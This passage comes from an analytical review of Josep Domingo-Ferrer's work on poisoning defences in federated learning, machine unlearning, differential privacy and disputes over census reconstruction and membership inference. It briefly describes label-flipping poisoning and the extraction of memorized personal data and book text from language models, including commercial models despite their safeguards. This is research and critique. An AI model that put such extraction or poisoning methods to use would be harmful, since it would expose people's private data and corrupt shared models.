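Three of the same researchers acknowledged this a year later. Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning*, pointed out that the server in the co-utile protocol still has whole updates to attack. Their solution is for participants to swap random parts of their updates in pairs. Suppose Anna's update is (2, 4, 6, 8), Biel's is (1, 3, 5, 7), and they swap the second and fourth numbers:

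| | Original update | Update sent to the server |
|---|---|---|
| Anna | (2, 4, 6, 8) | (2, 3, 6, 7) |
| Biel | (1, 3, 5, 7) | (1, 4, 5, 8) |
| Average | (1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 7.5) | (1.5, 3.5, 5.5, 7.5) |

Swapping numbers doesn't change the average because every number keeps its position. Anna and Biel agree in secret on which positions to swap. Each hides the numbers under a random mask that only the server can remove, after the mixing, so neither can read the other's numbers and the server gets only the mixed updates.

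The server checks the size and direction of each mixed update and adjusts the sender's reputation. Anna may lose reputation because Biel gave her poisoned numbers, so she also keeps her own score for each partner and stops swapping with those who have harmed her. The design assumes that at most 20% of participants are attackers.

Jebreel and colleagues tested it with that share of attackers on four data sets. In one test the attackers relabelled pictures of cats as dogs. Accuracy on cats fell from 71% to 54% with no defence, but stayed at about 69% with fragment swapping. Among existing defences, accuracy was highest with FoolsGold, at 67%, and fell to 43% with multi-Krum. On film reviews FoolsGold did about as well as fragment swapping. Swapping added at most 1.3 seconds per participant per round, even for a model with 15 million parameters.

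To test privacy, they tried to reconstruct participants' pictures from their updates, and recovered recognizable pictures from ordinary updates but only noise from mixed ones. This result is encouraging, but the attack treated each mixed update separately. Adding Anna's and Biel's mixed updates gives the sum of their original ones, so a server that worked out who had swapped with whom might be able to attack the sum. A participant who colluded with the server could also reveal which positions were swapped.

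This may be why the method appears to protect privacy without making the model less accurate. Zhang and Gu (2022) showed in *No free lunch theorem for security and utility in federated learning* that protecting privacy generally means losing some usefulness. Swapping doesn't change the average, but it probably gives the server more information to exploit than strong noise or encryption would.

#### Honest participants who look like attackers

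Defences that look for unusual updates can also penalize participants for having unusual data. In the fragment method, the server ignores participants whose reputation is in the bottom quarter, so once reputations have spread out, about a quarter of participants have no influence, even if all are honest. Jebreel and colleagues noticed that their defence penalized some honest participants in a test on census records. They had divided the data among participants at random, and left the harder case, in which participants' data differ systematically, for later work.

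Domingo-Ferrer and others had already begun to work on that case. *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning*, a 2020 conference paper by Khandpur Singh, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues, proposed two ways to tell minorities from attackers. Khandpur Singh, Blanco-Justicia and Domingo-Ferrer added a third in *Fair detection of poisoning attacks in federated learning on non-i.i.d. data* (2023). The methods are meant to ensure that honest participants from a minority are no more likely than others to have an update rejected.

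The first method uses microaggregation again. Members of minorities tell the other participants about relevant characteristics, such as gender, ethnicity or sexual orientation, and the participants use these to form clusters. Each cluster trains its own model, and an update that is unusual even within its cluster is suspect. The server then combines the models, giving larger clusters more weight. The second and third methods don't require participants to disclose these characteristics, because they look for clusters in the updates themselves. One treats the updates as a mixture of bell-shaped distributions, and the other, DBSCAN, looks for regions where updates are dense. Updates that resemble one another may come from a minority, so the server rejects only isolated ones.

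On three data sets, the resulting models were more accurate than those trained with existing defences. The tests covered only attackers who swap labels, such as "cat" and "dog". The first method asks people to reveal some of the information that federated learning should keep private, and it relies on them to tell the truth. With the other two, the updates alone may not show whether a small cluster of similar updates comes from a minority or from attackers with a common goal. FoolsGold, the rival defence in the fragment tests, treats similarity as a sign of attack.

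Gangwal, Conti and Pauselli (2025) report that when participants' data differ, existing defences still often reject honest outliers while letting malicious updates through. It is also unclear whether the methods for detecting minorities would work with fragment swapping, because they require the server to see whole updates and swapping would make the clusters less distinct.

### Machine unlearning

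European law gives people the right to have their personal data erased. If a company has trained a model on the data, deleting the original records may not be enough, because the model may have memorized them. The company can retrain the model without them, but this takes a lot of computation if requests keep arriving. Machine unlearning is the search for ways to remove the data's influence from the model with less computation. Domingo-Ferrer's group summed up its view of the methods for language models in the title of a January 2025 article, *Unlearning in Large Language Models: We Are Not There Yet*.

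In *Efficient Unlearning with Privacy Guarantees*, Domingo-Ferrer, Jebreel and Sánchez (2026) criticize all three existing kinds of unlearning method. Exact methods remove the data completely but can require more computation than retraining. The best known, SISA, trains separate models on separate parts of the data, so that only the models trained on the affected parts need retraining. Approximate methods adjust the finished model quickly, but the only evidence that the data no longer influences it comes from tests. Certified methods add noise to the model's parameters to make it hard to distinguish from a model trained without the data, but many rely on mathematical assumptions that neural networks do not satisfy.

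Their alternative, EUPG, which they first posted in July 2025, starts from a legal argument. Data protection law no longer applies to properly anonymized data, so a company can satisfy a request by making sure that the model retains only an anonymized trace of the person. It does this as follows:

1. Before training, the company makes a protected copy of the data, using differential privacy or probabilistic k-anonymity, for example.
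2. It trains a base model on the protected copy and keeps it.
3. It trains a copy of the base model a little further on the original data to recover accuracy, and puts this version into use. At this stage nobody's data have a formal guarantee.
4. When someone asks to be forgotten, the company discards the version in use, returns to the base model and repeats the short training on the original data without that person's records.

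The new model has then been trained on the person's data only in protected form. Further training cannot undo the protection, so the guarantee holds for any type of model.

Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues compared EUPG with full retraining, SISA and a recent certified method on three files of personal records and a collection of small pictures. The table shows accuracy after forgetting 5% of the training data, and the time this took, for a file of census incomes and for the pictures:

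| Method | Incomes: accuracy | Incomes: time | Pictures: accuracy | Pictures: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full retraining | 85.2% | 18.0 s | 94.3% | 417 s |
| SISA | 85.3% | 38.0 s | 69.2% | 530 s |
| Certified method | 85.6% | 1.5 s | 45.9% | 24 s |
| EUPG, k = 30 | 85.6% | 1.2 s | 85.4% | 24 s |
| EUPG, ε = 1 | 85.6% | 1.2 s | 83.2% | 24 s |

On the income file, EUPG was as accurate as retraining and about fifteen times faster. SISA was slow because the deleted records were scattered across all its parts, which is its worst case. On the pictures, EUPG was far better than the other two alternatives but at least nine points less accurate than retraining. Users would see most of that loss of accuracy before anyone asked to be forgotten, since the k = 30 version in use had an accuracy of 85.9%, compared with 94.7% for an ordinary model. Longer training on the original data narrows the gap.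 With ε = 1, increasing the number of training passes from 5 to 50 raised accuracy after unlearning to 92.6%, but would remove most of the time saved.

EUPG also takes longer to prepare. For the pictures with k = 30, protecting the data and training both versions took about 825 seconds, roughly twice as long as ordinary training. Each request then takes nearly 400 seconds less, which makes up for the longer preparation by about the second request.

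The researchers tested the unlearning by attacking the models to find out whether the deleted records had been in the training data. For every method, the attack did little or no better than guessing. This result is of little use in judging how strong EUPG's protection is, because in a separate test on heart patients' records the attack also did no better than guessing against base models with ε as high as 300. The main argument for EUPG is therefore its formal guarantee.

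That guarantee holds only if the remaining data don't give the deleted person away, as a relative's records might, and the attacker has no access to the model from before the deletion. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues note that most other methods, including full retraining, also don't account for what an attacker learned earlier. But people may well have saved the earlier model or its answers. *Dual-View Inference Attack* (2025) shows that someone who can query an image classifier both before and after unlearning can learn more about the people whose data remain. EUPG gives those people no guarantee, because the company used their original records for the final training.

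In 2025 the group also proposed DP2Unlearning, which uses differential privacy in training to prepare language models for later deletions. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues now plan to extend EUPG to language models and image generators, where copyright holders may also demand deletion. They argue that the size of the training data is no obstacle, because most of it is public web data that nobody is likely to want removed, so only the rest would need protection. This seems optimistic, because many public pages contain personal information or copyrighted work.

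## His argument that privacy attacks are overstated

Since 2020, Domingo-Ferrer has argued that the risk of a model leaking its training data is smaller than much of the literature suggests, although he takes that risk seriously in his work on federated learning and unlearning. He also argues that differential privacy, the usual remedy, often greatly reduces accuracy while guaranteeing little privacy.

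### Differential privacy with a large ε

In *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2020) complained that companies promise differential privacy but choose an ε too large to guarantee much privacy. Dwork recommends an ε of 1 or less. Apple reportedly used 6 on its computers and 14 on its phones, and Google used up to 9. Frank McSherry, who helped invent differential privacy, has called 14 pointless.

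Suppose a phone asks its owner a yes-or-no question and sometimes flips the answer before sending it to the company. At ε = 8, it needs to flip only about one answer in 3,000. If the company asks again every day, the values of ε add up, but Apple added them only within a single day. At 6 a day, the real total would be 42 after a week. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues consider restarting the count each day worse than using large values of ε.

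The same problem arises in machine learning, because training passes over the same records many times. Researchers keep the total below 10 by using a looser definition, which adds a small number δ to the right-hand side of the inequality. If δ is close to one divided by the number of records, a procedure can satisfy the definition while publishing a few people's complete records. Well-known experiments have used values about that size. But the noise developers normally add in training does not fail in this way, so the objection concerns what the definition permits more than what happens in practice.

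Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues (2022), in *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy*, asked whether ordinary measures against overfitting would protect people as well. An overfitted model has learned details of its training examples instead of general patterns, so it responds differently to those examples than to new ones, which helps an attacker recognize them. Two common measures are dropout, which randomly disconnects parts of the network during training, and regularization, which penalizes large weights. The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The attacker's advantage is the share of members the attack flags minus the share of non-members it flags.

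| Training method | Accuracy on new pictures | Attacker's advantage | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 67.4% | 0.64 | 88 s |
| Dropout and regularization | 71.8% | 0.10 | 97 s |
| Differential privacy, ε = 8 | 44.0% | 0.09 | 3,819 s |
| Differential privacy, ε = 1 | 37.8% | 0.10 | 3,830 s |

Dropout and regularization made the model more accurate and stopped the attack about as well as differential privacy did, in a fraction of the time. But the attacker's advantage stayed near 0.1 whether ε was 0.1 or over 480, so the attack was probably too weak to show how much protection stronger noise adds. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues acknowledge that an attack shows only the minimum a model leaks, while differential privacy limits the maximum.

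They argue that this limit rules nothing out above ε = 1, because their formula for the greatest possible advantage, exp(ε) − 1, then exceeds 1. That formula overstates the greatest possible advantage. In the phone example, an attacker who believes every answer has an advantage of 0.46 at ε = 1 and 0.76 at ε = 2, and no procedure that satisfies the strict definition allows more. The guarantee therefore weakens gradually as ε grows, though almost nothing remains of it at ε = 8.

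Defenders of differential privacy also object to judging a defence by its average effect. In *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses Are Misleading*, Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr (2024) measured leakage for the most vulnerable records. None of the heuristic defences they studied did as well as carefully tuned differentially private training, even when that training used an ε too large to give a meaningful guarantee.

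The loss of accuracy has also shrunk. In 2022, De and colleagues at DeepMind reached 81.4% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8. In 2025, Google released VaultGemma, a one-billion-parameter language model trained from scratch at ε = 2. However, Google rated it about as useful as ordinary models from five years earlier, and the guarantee covers single passages of text, not everything written about one person. Domingo-Ferrer's complaint about lost accuracy therefore still has merit, but "true" differential privacy is now more attainable than it looked in 2022.

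### Reconstructing the US census

The US Census Bureau protected the 2010 census mainly by swapping some households' records between places. It then published exact tables, many of them for single blocks. An attacker can combine such tables to rebuild the records behind them, which is called reconstruction. *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (Abowd, Adams and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a block in Yankton, South Dakota, with one resident. One table shows that the resident is white, another that he is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third that he is not Hispanic. For larger blocks, software finds a set of records that fits all the tables. The attacker can then match address, sex and age against a commercial list with names to learn the race and ethnicity of named people. The Bureau chose differential privacy for the 2020 census partly because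 of its own tests of this attack.

Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023), in *Database Reconstruction Is Not So Easy and Is Different from Reidentification*, replied that rebuilding records is not the same as finding out whose they are. They imagine a block with ten men, all 44, white and not Hispanic. An attacker with a list of their names would assign the right race and ethnicity to all ten, and the Bureau's method would count ten successes. But the attacker could not tell which record belongs to which man. If the records also gave each man's position in his household, and all ten positions differed, the attacker would have only a one-in-ten chance of assigning a given man the right position.

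They also considered the Bureau's comparison of methods unfair. The swapped tables kept the exact total and voting-age population of every block, while the differentially private version kept exact populations only for states. Exact counts for small places make reconstruction easy under either method. The Bureau had also raised its overall ε from 4.5 to 39.9, and the results still contained absurdities, such as 14 people living in a bend of the Chicago River.

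Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer add that with such an ε any American might be reidentifiable. This goes too far, because ε limits what the best possible attack could achieve and does not estimate what a real attack would achieve. Domingo-Ferrer makes much the same distinction when he criticizes attacks on machine learning.

Another objection came from Muralidhar (2022), who argued in *A Re-examination of the Census Bureau Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack* that a practically infinite number of reconstructions fit the same tables, and that each gives people different identities. Bureau researchers replied in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) that he had used the wrong categories and an unrepresentative block.

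Abowd and colleagues then calculated how much any two reconstructions of a block could differ. In 70% of inhabited blocks, with 97 million residents, all possible reconstructions were identical when ages were grouped in bands. An attacker can do this calculation from public tables and so knows which blocks' reconstructions are certain. They are certain to match only the file after swapping, so a reconstructed record may still differ from what the person told the census.

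They also tested the argument about the ten men. With commercial lists, the attack gave the right race and ethnicity for 41% of the people it matched, while guessing the most common combination in each block was right for 46%. The critics were therefore right that, on average, the attack did no better than guessing. But guessing always fails for people whose race and ethnicity are not the most common combination in their block. In the fully determined blocks, 3.4 million such people were also the only ones of their sex and age band, and the attack was right about 95% of them. Nobody could have learned this from the tables if those people's records had been left out.

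This is the strongest reply to Domingo-Ferrer's side because it separates what a census reveals about a neighbourhood from what it reveals about a person. It concerns only the race and ethnicity of about 1% of the population. Abowd and colleagues suggest that other tables could expose more sensitive facts, such as a same-sex marriage or an adopted child, but did not try to reconstruct them.

Travis Dick and colleagues had proposed repeating a reconstruction many times and ranking the records by how often they appear. In *An examination of the alleged privacy threats of confidence-ranked reconstruction*, Sánchez, Jebreel and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiments of Dick's team and found that the top of the ranking consists of the most common records. At block level, as many as 800 people shared the same record. The attack also produced kinds of record that did not exist, 4 to 48 times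 as many as there were real kinds.

Dick and colleagues answered that sharing a record does not protect people who also share a confidential value, like the two teachers in the clinic file. Sánchez and colleagues accept this in principle, but reply that such disclosure requires the file to cover everyone, all matching people to have the same value, and the reconstruction not to invent conflicting records. They say this method invents many. Their criticism of the ranking is convincing, but the Bureau later singled out people with rare characteristics without using a ranking, and the criticism does not answer that result.

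Simson Garfinkel, who helped carry out the Bureau's study, defended the switch to differential privacy in *Comment to Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer (2023)*, and Muralidhar and Domingo-Ferrer stood by their arguments in a rejoinder. Abowd and colleagues have since compared the alternatives and concluded that stronger swapping or withholding tables would have either failed to protect people or made the figures too inaccurate for drawing electoral districts. On the other side, *It's None of Their Damn Business*, a history of census privacy, points out that there is no documented case of an outsider using census data to reveal an identified person's answers.

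### Attacks on trained models

In his 2025 paper on privacy attacks, Domingo-Ferrer extends the argument to membership inference. He asks what Alice could learn about her neighbour Neil by attacking a model, and sets two conditions for a conclusive answer. First, the training data must cover the whole population. Otherwise the record she finds may be a stranger's, as with the notary in the clinic file. But if the data cover everyone, she already knows that Neil is in them. She can then learn something new only if the second condition also holds, that everyone who matches him has the same value for the attribute she wants, such as income. Few training sets meet both conditions, and a developer can easily prevent them from being met by training on a sample or making sure that matching records have different values for that attribute.

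This argument works best for tables with a few broad columns. If Alice has a photograph of Neil, or a long text he wrote, she need not worry that a match belongs to a stranger. Membership can also be revealing when the data don't cover the whole population, as Domingo-Ferrer's own example of a model trained only on people with one disease implies. He also sets a high standard by asking for certainty, since an employer or insurer might act on a strong suspicion.

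Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference*, turned from the data to the attacks themselves. They examined 13 influential attacks on models that classify pictures, text or personal records, in 61 combinations of attack and data set. Besides the requirements on the data, they set four conditions for a realistic threat:

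| Condition | Test | How many passed |
|---|---|---|
| The model is not overfitted | Accuracy on training data is at most 10 points above accuracy on new data | 10 of the 37 combinations with enough information |
| The model is good enough to use | Accuracy is within 5% of the best known | 12 of the 50 combinations with enough information |
| The attack is reliable | At least 95% of flagged records are members when one candidate in ten is a member | 16 of 61 combinations |
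| The attack is affordable | It needs at most one extra model and modest computation | 5 of 13 attacks |

No attack met all four conditions on any data set. Two attacks on models that recognize handwritten digits came closest, but one required 50 extra models and the other was unreliable.

The condition on reliability matters because most tests use equal numbers of members and non-members. Suppose an attack flags 10% of members and 1% of non-members. If half of 10,000 candidates are members, it flags 500 members and 50 non-members, so 91% of the candidates it flags are members. If only 100 of the 10,000 are members, it flags 10 members and 99 non-members, and the share falls to 9%. An attacker who wants to know whether one particular person was in the training data is usually closer to the second case.

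Some attacks pass this test. LiRA, which trains many copies of a model with and without the target record, flagged 11.2% of members and 0.001% of non-members on one collection of pictures. Even if only one candidate in a hundred were a member, about 99% of the records it flagged would be members. But the model it attacked was badly overfitted, classifying 100% of training pictures correctly but only 60% of new ones, and the attack needed at least 32 extra models. Jebreel and colleagues cite a later study in which LiRA's performance collapsed under realistic conditions.

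Their review shows that the published tests provide little evidence about well-made models, but not that the attacks would fail on them, since many papers did not report the figures needed to judge. Two of the conditions are also debatable. Companies use models that are more than 5% less accurate than the best in the world, and a determined attacker may need few resources to train 32 copies of a small model.

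Domingo-Ferrer gives less space to property inference attacks, which reveal something about the training data as a whole, such as that a face generator was trained mainly on pictures of white men. Such a finding may embarrass the developer but does not expose anyone in the pictures. He makes an exception for federated learning, where all of one participant's data may describe the same person, the owner of a phone.

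He considers reconstruction of training data impractical in most cases. An attacker could run a membership attack on every possible record, but 100 ages, 500 jobs and 1,000 postcodes already make 50 million combinations. For a text or picture with 64 bits of information or more, trying every possibility is as infeasible as guessing a cryptographic key. Attacks that work backwards from training updates need access to those updates, which outsiders have only in settings such as federated learning. An attacker who obtains a plausible picture cannot be sure whether it was in the training data.

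### Memorized text

Language models are the hardest case for this argument, because an attacker can supply a few opening words and let the model continue, rather than try every possible text. In 2021 Carlini and colleagues used prompts to recover hundreds of passages from the training data of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Some contained names, telephone numbers and email addresses, and some appeared in only one training document. An attacker can easily check a telephone number by calling it.

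Larger models have memorized much longer texts. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper et al., 2025) found that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorized some books almost entirely, including the first Harry Potter novel. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed et al., 2026) obtained long, nearly word-for-word stretches of books from commercial models, despite safeguards against this. These results show that reconstruction can succeed without an exhaustive search, although they don't measure how often a model would reveal a private person's details, because such famous books probably appear many times in the training data.

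Domingo-Ferrer answers that prompting for known content is still guesswork, and that membership attacks on language models barely beat chance on pretraining data. He acknowledges that these attacks work far better on the smaller, often more sensitive datasets used for fine-tuning.

He also disputes an older study by Carlini and colleagues, which found that only differential privacy completely prevented memorization. They had planted random sequences in the training data, and he objects that such sequences are unusually easy to detect. That is true, but he notes in the same paper that unusual records are more sensitive. A test with unusual records may therefore exaggerate the average risk but fairly represent the risk to the people who most need protection. The 2026 review leaves generative models to future work and accepts that they can memorize and leak training data.

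### European rules

Domingo-Ferrer argues that European rules implicitly treat releasing a trained model as about as dangerous as releasing its training data. This may push developers towards defences such as differential privacy, which he says can lower accuracy by ten points or more at a meaningful ε. European companies would then find it harder to catch up with American and Chinese ones. The 2026 review suggests relaxing the rules for predictive models unless better attacks appear.

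The law is less absolute than he suggests. His own unlearning method relies on its exemption for anonymous data. Under Recital 26 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), whether data are anonymous depends on the means that someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person, given their cost, the time they take and the available technology. Jebreel and colleagues cite this recital to support their own condition on cost.

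The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, applied the same test to AI models in Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. According to the Board, regulators should decide case by case whether a model trained on personal data is anonymous. A model counts as anonymous if the likelihood of extracting personal data from it, or of obtaining them through queries, is insignificant. Differential privacy is one of several measures a developer can cite, but it is not required. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in place. Its duties for providers of general-purpose models, which have applied since August 2025, mainly concern documentation, copyright and a public summary of the training data, and they do not require differential privacy either.

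The disagreement is therefore about who has to prove what. Domingo-Ferrer would have developers add burdensome protection only when a realistic attack threatens someone, whereas under the opinion, a developer who calls a model anonymous should document why extraction is unlikely. The opinion lists membership inference and reconstruction among the attacks developers should test against. His criteria could help regulators decide which of those tests deserve weight, at least for predictive models. They offer much less reason to relax the rules for a language model that reproduces its training data.
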